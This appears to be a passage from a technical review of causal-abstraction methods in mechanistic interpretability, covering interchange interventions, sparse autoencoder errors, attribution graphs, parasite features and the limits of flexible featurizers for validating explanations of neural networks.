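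For the third task, they looked for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that holds the language spoken in a city separately from other facts about the city, such as its country. Overall accuracy was only 14.3%, but it was about 98% in two buckets, one mostly of English-speaking cities and the other mostly of Spanish-speaking ones.

High accuracy within a bucket can be weak evidence of a causal effect. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should leave the answer unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would score 100%. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general. In the logic task, the final answer is true whenever "o₁ and o₂" is true, so swaps within that bucket can also hardly fail. Showing that a variable has an effect requires a bucket with inputs for which the high-level model predicts a different answer after a swap.

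### When the next input breaks the explanation

The fewer inputs and interventions an explanation covers, the less it has to get right. Beckers and Halpern show this with two unrelated models, each with one permitted background setting and no permitted interventions. Each model counts as an exact transformation of the other under the original definition if we map every state of each model to the one state the other enters.

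The LessWrong post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives a less extreme example. A network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and its output depends only on x₁, through a hidden unit. Suppose we consider only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). A high-level chain that starts from x₂ instead of x₁ then passes the test, including when we intervene on the hidden unit. It correctly predicts that changing (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises the output by 1 and that the whole effect passes through the hidden unit. But it has the wrong input as the cause, so on (1, 0) it predicts 0 while the network outputs 1.

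One commenter generalizes the point, arguing that if an abstraction is valid on n inputs, we can construct another network that behaves identically on those inputs but breaks the abstraction on input n + 1. The post's author agrees and finds this unsurprising, since any such method needs assumptions about untested inputs. The author's main objection is that the explanation misdescribes the mechanism even on the original two inputs.

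Another reader replies that explanations may reasonably cover only a narrow set of inputs, because networks can learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs and fail on unusual ones. The explanation should then include the condition under which it holds, here x₁ = x₂. The author accepts that adding the condition makes the predictions correct, but not that it makes the explanation a good account of the mechanism.

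The author is right about the claim that x₂ is the cause, since the stated condition rules out the comparison that would test it. A more modest explanation that treats the two inputs as a single variable would avoid the error and keep the correct claim about the hidden unit. In this small network, a run on (1, 0) also shows whether x₂ is the cause. For a language model, researchers can test a stated condition on new inputs. Li and colleagues did this with their classifiers, but their new prompts came from the same templates as the old ones.

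## Sparse autoencoders and other featurizers that can only be undone approximately

A partial value map leaves some activations without a high-level value. Sparse autoencoders create a problem one step earlier, in the featurizer. Writing their features back into a network usually puts it in a state that no input produces, even if nobody has edited a feature. Sparse autoencoders are still popular because they can find features without a starting hypothesis.

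### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder turns an activation vector h of n numbers into a longer list of k features. It usually multiplies h by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative results with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ + b

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its decoder direction and b is a constant vector. The reconstruction error is ε = h − ĥ. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used 64 features per activation dimension.

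Training typically minimizes a loss with two terms, summed over many activations:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ)

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes active features. The second term also stops the reconstruction error from reaching zero. Suppose an activation equals a times a decoder direction of length 1, and only that feature is active, with value z. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so the reconstruction falls short by λ/2.

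Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this shrinkage in a small artificial network. Keeping the same features active for each activation and refitting only their strengths raised the strengths by 22.5% on average and cut the squared error by 91%. Another design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. Its strengths had no consistent bias, but refitting them still cut the squared error by 65%.

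A TopK autoencoder can't reach zero error in general either. Bal's network had an eight-dimensional layer, and the best autoencoder used four features at a time. Its reconstructions therefore lie on a finite number of four-dimensional surfaces, and almost every point in the eight-dimensional space is outside them.

### Why zero error would not be enough

Geiger and colleagues argue that if the decoder rebuilt every activation perfectly, the encoder and decoder would form a bijective translation.

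But when there are more features than activation dimensions, a perfect decoder only gives a bijection between activations and the feature lists that the encoder can produce. It doesn't let a researcher set each feature independently. Take an activation that is a single number, h, with two features:

z₁ = max(h, 0)

z₂ = max(−h, 0)

The decoder returns z₁ − z₂, which always equals h, so the error is zero. At h = 1 the features are (1, 0). If we set z₂ to 1 and hold z₁ at 1, the decoder returns 0, and the encoder maps that to (0, 0), so neither feature keeps the value we gave it.

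The same happens at larger sizes. An encoder of this kind is linear within each region of activation space, so the feature lists it produces fill at most n dimensions of a k-dimensional space. Zero reconstruction error therefore ensures that reading the features and writing them back leaves the activation unchanged, but it does not ensure that a feature we set to a new value will still have that value when we read it again.

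Copying a complete feature list from one input to another would still work with zero error, because the encoder can produce that list. But mediation through one feature combines that feature's value from one input with all the other features' values from another, and there may be no activation that the encoder maps to that combination.

### Keeping the error

If a researcher decodes the edited features and puts the result into the network, the output changes because of both the edit and the reconstruction error. The usual repair keeps the original activation and adds only the difference that the edit makes:

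h′ = h + D(z′) − D(z)

D is the decoder, and z and z′ are the features before and after the edit. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula on image models because the reconstruction error would otherwise be mixed with the effect of the edit. If no feature changes, h′ equals h exactly.

The formula decodes the edited features and adds the original error back. The features and error together lose no information about the activation, since h = D(z) + ε. But encoding the edited activation may still not return the edited features.

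Suppose an autoencoder has two decoder directions, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Its encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and clips negative results to zero. For the activation (1, 0), the features are 1 and 0.6. The decoder returns (1.36, 0.48), so the error is (−0.36, −0.48).

Suppose we set the first feature to 0 and hold the second at 0.6. The decoder returns (0.36, 0.48), and adding the error back gives (0, 0). The encoder then gives 0 for both features, even though we held the second at 0.6.

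| Activation | How we get it | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | original | 1 | 0.6 |
| (0.36, 0.48) | edit, error left out | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| (0, 0) | edit, error added back | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0.75) | solving for the intended values | 0 | 0.6 |

The repair fails because it subtracts the first direction, which overlaps with the second. Perpendicular directions would avoid this, but a layer can't have more perpendicular directions than dimensions. The last row shows that an activation with the intended features exists here, but reaching it requires moving in a different direction. With many more features than dimensions, there may be no such activation.

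This can produce mediated effects for a feature that has no influence of its own. Suppose the rest of the network outputs the second feature and ignores the first. Let input x produce the activation (1, 0) and input x′ produce (0, 0.75). The first feature is 1 for x and 0 for x′, while the second is 0.6 for both, so the output is 0.6 for both inputs.

To find the indirect effect through the first feature, we set it to 0 on input x. The repaired edit gives (0, 0), and the output falls to 0. To find the direct effect, we hold the first feature at 1 on input x′. This gives (1, 0.75), where the output is 1.2.

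| Mediator: the first feature | Total | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level model in which the output copies the second feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network, with the repaired edit | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

The network's figures are correct for moving along the first decoder direction, but not for changing the first feature while holding the second fixed, because the edit changed both features.

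The measured effect of removing a feature also depends on the baseline. The unedited reconstruction, (1.36, 0.48), gives an output of 1.2, and the edited one, (0.36, 0.48), gives 0.6. The original activation also gives 0.6, so comparing the edited reconstruction with it would wrongly suggest that removing the feature did nothing. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, avoid this mistake in their main analysis by comparing reconstructions with and without the feature. Here that comparison gives an effect of −0.6, the same as the repaired edit. The two methods agree because this output is linear over the range involved, but they can differ in a real network.

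### The error as a node of its own

Marks and colleagues treated each autoencoder error as a node in their circuits, which a researcher can patch like a feature but which has no interpretation. They trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small language model, for the outputs of its attention layers, the outputs of its MLPs (the blocks of neurons between attention layers) and its residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds). The errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

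They measure a node's indirect effect by patching it between inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and recording how much the model's probability of "are" relative to "is" changes. Doing this for every node would take too long, so they estimate the effects from gradients.

The gradient also shows how an effect divides between features and error. If the input changes, the change in the activation is

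Δh = Δz₁d₁ + … + Δzₖdₖ + Δε

Taking the dot product of both sides with the gradient g of the output gives, to a first approximation,

effect through the activation = Δz₁(g·d₁) + … + Δzₖ(g·dₖ) + g·Δε

The named features account for the whole effect only if the last term is zero. In the two-feature example, the first feature contributes −0.6 and the second contributes nothing. The error changes from (−0.36, −0.48) to (−0.36, 0.27) and contributes 0.6, so the total effect is zero. Counting only the named features would give an effect of −0.6.

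Marks and colleagues tested how much the errors matter on tasks where the model must choose the verb form that agrees with a subject. They replaced every node outside a circuit with its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Fewer than 100 nodes were enough to preserve most of the performance, whereas preserving half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Removing the residual-stream errors severely reduced performance, while removing the attention and MLP errors reduced it less. Removing a few nodes from the model eliminated its performance even with every error left in place. The named features were therefore necessary for the task, but not sufficient without the errors.

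*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a LessWrong post from an AI Safety Camp project, repeated the test on a larger model, Gemma-2 2B, and also found that the residual-stream errors mattered most. The post warns that averages can mislead. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes seemed to recover 83% of performance, but the figure fell to 53% when the researchers kept only the 16,433 prompts, out of 50,538, on which the model clearly preferred the right verb. The circuit worked well on about half of the individual prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

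In the discussion below the post, one commenter considers why the errors matter, citing a finding by Engels and colleagues that only about half of the error can be predicted linearly from the activation. This half may contain features that the autoencoder has not learned, and the rest may be noise that the autoencoder introduces. If only the noise matters, restoring the error might help only because it returns the network to a typical state. One of the researchers replies that copying an error from one prompt to another shifts the model towards the first prompt's verb, which suggests that the error holds information about the first prompt. The commenter accepts that this weakens the simpler explanation, although both explanations could be partly true. Nobody had yet tested the two halves separately.

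Researchers can still use autoencoder features to change a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then removed the features in its circuit that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and accuracy for gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%. Researchers can measure the overall effect of such an edit without knowing whether each feature was edited in isolation.

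### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applied a related method, the cross-layer transcoder, to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller 18-layer model. A cross-layer transcoder predicts the MLPs' outputs from their inputs. Each feature takes input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The transcoder therefore replaces part of the network's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a single activation vector.

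The transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The one for Haiku had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%. When the researchers replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with the transcoder, its most likely next word matched the original model's on half of the test prompts, all of which the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

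To study a single prompt, they add the missing errors back and fix the attention patterns at the values they took on that prompt. The outputs then match the original network's exactly, and an attribution graph shows how the input words, features and errors combine to produce them. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building these graphs, also includes error nodes.

Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, although in the real network a different input would produce different errors. The graph therefore leaves out every effect of the input that is mediated by an error, and we can't use it to calculate the total effect of changing the input.

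Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much influence comes from errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the input words rather than at error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from words and features.

| Example graph | Replacement score | Completeness score |
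|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |

Even in the better graph, about 39% of the influence starts at error nodes and can't be traced further back. The calculation ignores signs, so this is not the same as 39% of the total effect. Contributions of 0.6 and −0.6 both count as influence, though they cancel in the output.

On unusual inputs, the errors can dominate. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could see features related to refusal but could not trace what had activated them.

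Cross-layer features can also turn indirect effects into direct ones. On a prompt about capitals and countries, a graph made with separate transcoders contained a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph replaced this chain with features that contributed to many layers at once. If the original network does use such a chain, the cross-layer graph leaves out real mediators. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might compute its outputs by a different mechanism from the network's.

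To test whether the graph's underlying model responds like the original network, researchers made the same change in both. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. For pairs of features, the graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing the earlier feature. The graphs therefore give useful hypotheses about which features matter, but they don't reliably predict the size of an effect many layers later.

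### Predicting what an edit will do

Researchers often choose a feature because it is active when a behaviour occurs, then edit it to change that behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested whether a feature's activity during a behaviour predicts the effect of editing it. They studied GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1, each with an autoencoder at one layer, on eleven tasks such as naming a country's language. They kept the reconstruction error in every edit.

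In their example of how the two can differ, two activations are equal on every prompt, and the output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first has a slope of 1, but editing the first does nothing. More generally, they prove that ordinary prompts can't determine the effect of moving an activation in a direction in which it never varies, because any response by the network in that direction would fit the same observations.

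Guo and colleagues compared regression with a prediction from the network's gradient. When removing a single feature changed the output, the gradient predicted the right direction of change in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and regression did so in 17% to 35%. Regression did worse than chance because it often predicted no effect, which counted as wrong. It did this because it used only the last word position, where many of the features were inactive. Regression also had a problem with the size of effects. For the features chosen by their main discovery method, the effect estimated from the gradient was typically only 3% to 5% of the regression slope.

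The gradient's predictions were accurate for small edits and still useful for edits as large as a feature's maximum observed activation, but at five times that size, most were off by more than half. The gradient also predicts only the effect of moving the activation along a decoder direction, not whether the other features keep their values during the move.

Bal's audit found features that closely match a concept but have no effect when removed. Because the network was artificial, Bal knew the correct direction for each of the 22 concepts it stored in its eight dimensions. Bal matched each concept to the closest decoder direction, then presented the concept alone 500 times and checked whether the matching feature became active. In the best autoencoder, all 22 concepts had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, but two of the matching features never became active, so removing them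 changed nothing.

In a deliberately poor autoencoder, 17 of the 22 closest features never became active. Bal's abstract describes these as features that had passed the 0.90 threshold, but the recovery rate reported for this kind of autoencoder, 0.11, suggests that few of them had. In a more carefully controlled rerun, 18 features passed, and 3 of them never became active.

The failures in the good autoencoder occurred because the network stored some pairs of concepts in opposite directions along one line, and the autoencoder learned a single feature for each line. Its encoder clips negative values to zero, so the feature responds to one concept in the pair and never to the other. Bal's matching ignored the sign, so the feature counted as a match for both concepts, with similarities above 0.999.

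The encoder is therefore many-to-one for the second concept, giving 0 whether the concept is absent or strongly present, although these activations have different effects. Removing the feature does nothing because it is already at zero, but steering it to a negative value activates the second concept. In one case, this raised the intended output 310 times as much as it changed the average of the other outputs. A researcher who only removed the feature would miss this influence, while one who only steered it would wrongly infer that the feature detects the concept.

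Bal also examined a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5, because the true directions were unknown. Seven features passed, too few to estimate a general rate, and one of them never became active. One decoder direction was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so labeling a feature by its closest match can be badly misleading.

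When a feature has an effect, that effect may differ between prompts. Hoang and colleagues removed individual features from Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 contexts each and compared the resulting changes in the scores for every possible next word. They used three kinds of autoencoder with about 65,000 features each. Some features came from a task about which country a city is in, and others from tasks that involve copying or looking up something in the prompt.

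Few features had effects in a single consistent direction. Among the country features with enough data to analyse, the counts were 5 out of 7,715, 14 out of 1,167 and 6 out of 1,750 in the three autoencoders. Between 14% and 36% had effects that varied in only a few directions. Of 239 features selected from the copying and lookup tasks, only 3 had effects in a single direction and 3 more had a simple structure. The rest were diffuse or fitted none of the defined patterns.

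These features still affected the model's output. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to certain trigger words and the model had to give the right label. Removing nine selected features together, while keeping the reconstruction error, cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

An effect that varies in this way can still have a simple causal explanation. A feature that helps the model copy a word should raise the score for "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. A high-level model can represent this if it has one variable for whether copying happens and another for which word to copy. With only the first variable, it would have to assign copying the same effect on the output in both prompts.

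## The objection that a one-to-one map is too weak a safeguard

A one-to-one featurizer avoids the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders, and all three kinds of effect carry over exactly between the network and its features. Sceptics accept this but deny that it makes an explanation true of the network. Each layer has infinitely many one-to-one maps, and researchers usually search for one that makes interchange interventions succeed. Those interventions may succeed only because the chosen map builds the high-level model into the edits.

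### Matching any algorithm to any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that an unrestricted search always has such a map to find. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list that one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on, as is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. This property is called input-injectivity.
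- At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that produces it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to give each high-level variable its own unit and leave a spare one in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of the network under some bijective featurizer, for all interventions that use values the inputs produce.

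A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a network computes "x₁ and x₂" with two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, that copy its inputs, and it outputs true when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.5. The proposed high-level model produces the same outputs in an odd way. It computes V, which is true when the two inputs are equal, and then outputs "V and x₁".

This hypothesis fails when h₁ − h₂ is the feature for V and h₁ + h₂ is held fixed. Under the hypothesis, copying V from a run on (0, 0) into a run on (1, 0) should change the answer to true, but it moves the hidden units to (0.5, 0.5), where the network still answers false.

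Now suppose the featurizer can be any bijection. We start by giving each hidden state that an input produces a pair of arbitrary labels.

| Hidden units | First feature | Second feature | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | true |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | false |
| 1, 0 | 3 | 3 | false |
| 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | true |

Either feature alone identifies the input, so a value map can read V from the first feature, leaving the second as a forgotten variable. The same swap now gives the features (1, 3), which no input produces, so we can choose which hidden state they stand for. The high-level model predicts true, so we choose a state where the network outputs true, such as (2, 2). We give each of the twelve mixed pairs like this a different hidden state, one where the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. We can then pair the remaining feature values and hidden states in any one-to-one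 way. The interchange intervention accuracy is now 100%.

The mediated effects also agree. When the input changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the total effect in the high-level model is 1, all of it through V, and edits to the first feature give the same figures. These figures are correct for those edits only because we chose where the edits lead.

The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. Injectivity allows each feature to carry all the information about the input. The assumption about outputs ensures that hidden states exist for the mixed feature lists. Small changes to such a state don't change the answer, so there are enough states to avoid using any twice.

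The construction doesn't guarantee that the map is smooth, and the researchers themselves compare it to extreme overfitting. The theorem also doesn't show that anyone could learn the map from a limited number of examples. The researchers therefore ran experiments to test how much of the problem appears in practice.

### What flexible maps can fit

The experiments compared three kinds of bijection: the identity map, a linear map that preserves lengths and angles, and a reversible neural network, which is nonlinear. The first experiments used a three-layer network trained on the hierarchical equality task, where the high-level model computes whether the two items in each of two pairs are equal.

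With the linear map, accuracy for the two judgements fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the network holds them in an accessible form only in earlier layers. With a reversible network as the map, accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers. It exceeded 80% even when the map was applied to untrained networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

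One hypothesis was that the network copies its first input vector to an intermediate variable. Its accuracy stayed around 50% with every map. With only 1,000 training examples, the reversible network reached over 99% on those same examples, but with 1.28 million it could not get above 55%. The map that the theorem guarantees was probably too complicated for the reversible network to learn.

A further experiment used networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen. The task was to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)", where each letter stands for a comparison of two vectors. An algorithm can evaluate this as written, or as "B and (A or C)". The researchers trained one network to use each method, then tested each network for both methods. In the second layer, where each network had been trained to hold its method's variables, linear maps gave essentially perfect accuracy for that method and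 about 75% or 65% for the other, depending on the network. With the reversible network as the map, accuracy was nearly perfect for both methods, so the scores could not be used to tell which algorithm a network had been trained to use.

The language-model experiments used indirect object identification. In a prompt such as "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", the language model has to choose "Anna". The high-level model has one intermediate variable, which represents whether the giver was named first or second. The experiments covered four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. Yet with a reversible network as featurizer, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% for randomly initialised models of all four sizes.

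Randomly initialised models don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Presumably the featurizer learned which activations make the untrained later layers favour each name.

The researchers also followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. The model began to solve the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer reversible network had near-perfect accuracy from the start of training. Featurizers with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance improved, and came close to perfect only for the fully trained model. This suggests that training makes the relevant information easier to reach, although the researchers say they can't turn that intuition into a formal argument for linear maps.

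### Whether different inputs give different activations

If injectivity holds, a value map exists for every variable that can be computed from the input, so finding a value map is no evidence that the network uses the variable.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, maps inputs to activations one-to-one with probability 1 when its weights are random. Two given inputs can share an activation only if some weight takes one exact value, which has probability zero. Because there are only countably many pairs of inputs, the probability that any pair shares an activation is also zero. The proof assumes infinitely precise numbers and applies to the activations at all word positions together. The paper only conjectures that the same is true of a single position, where many interchange interventions take place.

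*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou et al., 2025) claims that language models in general map different prompts to different activations. If so, one could in principle recover a prompt from its activations.

An injective network can still map inputs that it treats alike to almost the same activations. In the equality network, no two of 1.28 million sampled inputs shared an activation vector. But in the third layer, the closest activations for inputs with the same two equality judgements were only about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs with different judgements. The network had kept the other details of the input only as tiny differences in activation. A flexible enough featurizer can magnify these differences and turn them into a variable.

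### Parasite features

Restricting researchers to linear maps would rule out the constructions above, but Sutter and colleagues show that linear maps can also make a false explanation pass. In activation space, a discriminating direction is one along which activations separate inputs by some property, and a steering direction is one along which moving the activation changes the output predictably. A parasite feature joins a discriminating direction to a steering direction that is unrelated to it in the network's own computation.

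The thought experiment starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, then adds a neuron whose value is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves exactly as before.

For example, let g be the new neuron and n the coordinate that controls the verb. Suppose n is −0.5 for singular subjects and 0.5 for plural ones, and the model chooses a plural verb when n is above zero. Then "the man" gives (g, n) = (−1, −0.5), and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5). Rotating these coordinates by 45° gives a feature p = (g + n)/√2. Copying p from "the woman" into the run on "the man" raises both g and n by 1. The state becomes (0, 0.5), and the model chooses a plural verb.

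This seems to support a high-level model in which feminine subjects take plural verbs and p carries the information. The table gives the effects of changing "the man" to "the woman", counting a plural verb as 1.

| Model and output | Total | Direct | Indirect through p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, effect on n | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Network, effect on the verb | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| High-level model, effect on the verb | 1 | 0 | 1 |

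The featurizer is a rotation, so it preserves every effect of editing p. The high-level model also correctly predicts both mediated effects on the verb. Only the total effect shows that this model is wrong, because the network produces a singular verb for "the woman". A false explanation that also predicted the network's ordinary outputs would pass this check.

General invertible linear maps make parasites easier to build than rotations do, because they can read a feature along one direction and write it along another. A rotation uses the same direction for both. Suppose the two features are g and n − g/2. They determine g and n, so the map is invertible. For "the man", the second feature is 0. If we hold it there and change g from −1 to 1, n has to rise to 0.5. The edited state is (1, 0.5), which is the ordinary state for "the women". The feature we edit is the inert neuron g, and it appears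 to have an effect only because holding the second feature fixed forces n to change.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart along the discriminating direction, relative to the spread within each group. A swap between groups must move the activation far enough along the steering direction to change the output, while a swap within a group must leave the output unchanged. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

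The proof also requires the unedited network to agree with the high-level model already, because copying a feature from an input to itself changes nothing. Sutter and colleagues don't list this assumption. The gender example doesn't meet it, so in their experiment on that example they measured how far an edit shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs.

That experiment used Pythia-1B and a rotation followed by an invertible linear map on only two of the rotated coordinates. With the resulting feature, the subject's gender strongly controlled the verb's number, and did so more consistently across layers than with a rotation alone. Nobody would propose this feature as an explanation, so it is harmless in itself.

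Their experiment on two-digit addition is more worrying, because the *MIB* benchmark had treated a "carry the one" variable as a plausible part of the computation. If we copy this variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64, the answer should fall from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but the variable had not been found using rotations. It was found using the slightly more flexible map.

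Three findings suggest that the learned map used the carry signal to control the answer in a way the network itself does not. In the map's two coordinates, one diagonal separated sums with and without a carry, while the perpendicular diagonal controlled the answer. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions could line up. Removing both coordinates lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, although removing random pairs of coordinates typically lowered it even less. The strongest evidence is that the researchers could train maps that made the same carry signal change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, instead of the 10 that a carry is worth in addition, always with at least 96.6% accuracy.

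The total effect doesn't distinguish Llama from the high-level model, because both add correctly. Sutter and colleagues don't conclude that Llama lacks a carry variable, since it might store one nonlinearly. They also leave "causally unrelated" partly informal. One of their sufficient conditions for it is that the two directions concern unrelated things in the training data. This is true of gender and verb number, but not of carrying and the tens digit. The conclusion about addition therefore rests on the experimental evidence rather than on the definition.

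### Edits along directions the network ignores

Makelov and colleagues (2024) had already described a special case. According to Sutter and colleagues, the edits in that paper combine a direction that doesn't affect later layers with a dormant one, which can change the output but doesn't vary with the input. Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion, because the edit works through a pathway that the network was not using. Wu and colleagues (2024), including Makelov's coauthor Atticus Geiger, replied that an edit can use a direction that doesn't affect later layers and still be faithful, because the network's own representation of a variable may lie partly along it.

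A network with two hidden units, a and b, can illustrate either position. Let the output equal b, so that a has no effect on later layers, and let the feature be (a + b)/√2. Suppose first that a equals the input x and b is always 0. Copying the feature's value from the run on x = 1 into the run on x = 0 moves the hidden state to (0.5, 0.5) and raises the output to 0.5, even though x normally has no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues worry about this kind of illusion.

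If both units copy x instead, the same edit moves the hidden state from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the state that the input x = 1 produces. Part of the change lies along the ignored unit, but Wu and colleagues would say that the edit reproduces what the network does by itself.

The feature is identical in the two cases, so checking whether it overlaps with an ignored direction can't settle the dispute. Checking whether some input produces the edited state is more informative. That test would detect the illusion, but not the parasite that turns "the man" into "the women".

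### Simpler maps and new inputs

Researchers who want to keep learned featurizers usually reply by restricting them to a simple family. The experiment with known algorithms supports this restriction, since linear maps picked out the right algorithm and the reversible network did not. But it is hard to say how simple the family must be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* cites evidence that some recurrent networks store sequences in a fundamentally nonlinear way, so a linear search could miss variables that a network uses.

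Researchers faced the same trade-off earlier with probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from activations. They tried controlling for how much a probe could memorise and measuring accuracy against complexity, but never agreed on a solution. Parasite features make the problem harder, because even a two-coordinate addition to a rotation was flexible enough to produce them.

Another reply is to require the featurizer to work on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues cite *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) among the works that stress robustness and generalization. This requirement is a good answer to the theorem, which gives no guarantee about inputs the featurizer was not trained on.

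The most striking experimental result, the perfect scores on random models, seems to depend on memorising names. In the main test on indirect object identification, the training and test sentences differed but drew on the same names. When the researchers used separate sets of names, they could not find a working map for the random model. For the fully trained model, the reversible network still had perfect accuracy and the linear map did reasonably well.

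Parasites can pass this test. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues gave Llama short reviews and asked for the overall sentiment. They trained a map to link the *subject* of the review, entertainment or food, to the sentiment that the model reported, then tested it on nouns and adjectives that were not in the training set. Copying the feature from a review of the other kind made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to its alternative. Testing on new words detects a map that has memorised its examples, but the model separated the unfamiliar nouns by topic just as it had the familiar ones, and the steering direction still worked.

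### A fixed map that is not one-to-one

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) builds the high-level model without learning a featurizer. The method keeps some of a layer's units and replaces each of the others with a constant or a weighted sum of the units it keeps. The resulting smaller network is the high-level model. For example, if the next layer computes 2a + 3b + 1 and b is replaced with the constant 0.5, the smaller network computes 2a + 2.5.

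The state map is a projection that keeps the activations of the retained units and drops the rest. It is many-to-one because two states that differ only in the dropped units have the same image. But interventions don't need an inverse, because a researcher sets the retained units directly, and the other units in the original network keep their values from the base run. No one trains the map to make swaps succeed, so the theorem about unrestricted bijections gives no reason to distrust a high score.

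Asiaee proves a guarantee, or certificate, for this procedure. Suppose the same swap changes both networks, and compare their logits. If no logit differs by more than ε, the two networks can choose different answers only when the original's top answer leads by 2ε or less. This leads to

interchange intervention accuracy ≥ 1 − M(2ε) − D/ε²

where M(2ε) is the share of cases with a lead of at most 2ε, and D is the average squared difference in the logits. If the lead is always at least γ, the accuracy is at least 1 − 4D/γ². With a lead of at least 4 and a D of 0.2, for example, the networks agree on at least 95% of swaps.

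So the projection is safe for answers when the dropped units have little effect on the logits under the swaps a researcher cares about. This is an approximate version of the abstract invariance condition. The safeguard is measuring what the map discards, and it would not work if D came only from unedited runs.

Asiaee tested the smaller networks on 2,000 random interchange interventions in the last hidden layer of two image classifiers. The table gives the results for networks in which units were chosen by their estimated effect on the logits and replaced with constants.

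| Units kept | Classifier with 10 classes | Classifier with 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85.8% | 62.8% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 36.9% |
| 25% | 48.3% | 15.9% |

Even in the easier case, dropping a quarter of one layer causes disagreement on about one swap in seven. The method shows how much disagreement a many-to-one map causes, but the amount can be large.

Ordinary accuracy can also fall. On unedited images, the 100-class classifier was right 67.0% of the time with three quarters of the units kept, and 28.4% with a quarter. But after retraining, ordinary accuracy may no longer distinguish good replacements from bad ones. In a test on a small image transformer, Asiaee replaced up to three quarters of the hidden units in the final block's MLP with weighted sums. Accuracy fell from 84.6% to below 5%, but retraining brought it back to within 0.7 percentage points of the original, and choosing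 the units at random did just as well.

A fixed map can also depend on arbitrary details of the network's parameterization. In many networks, one can multiply a unit's activation by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100 without changing any output. A rule that keeps the highest-variance units is then more likely to keep that unit. When Asiaee rescaled units at random and kept half of them by this rule, the selections before and after overlapped about as much as random ones would. Multiplying each unit's variance by the squared size of its outgoing weights cancels the effect of rescaling, and this modified rule chose the same units every time.

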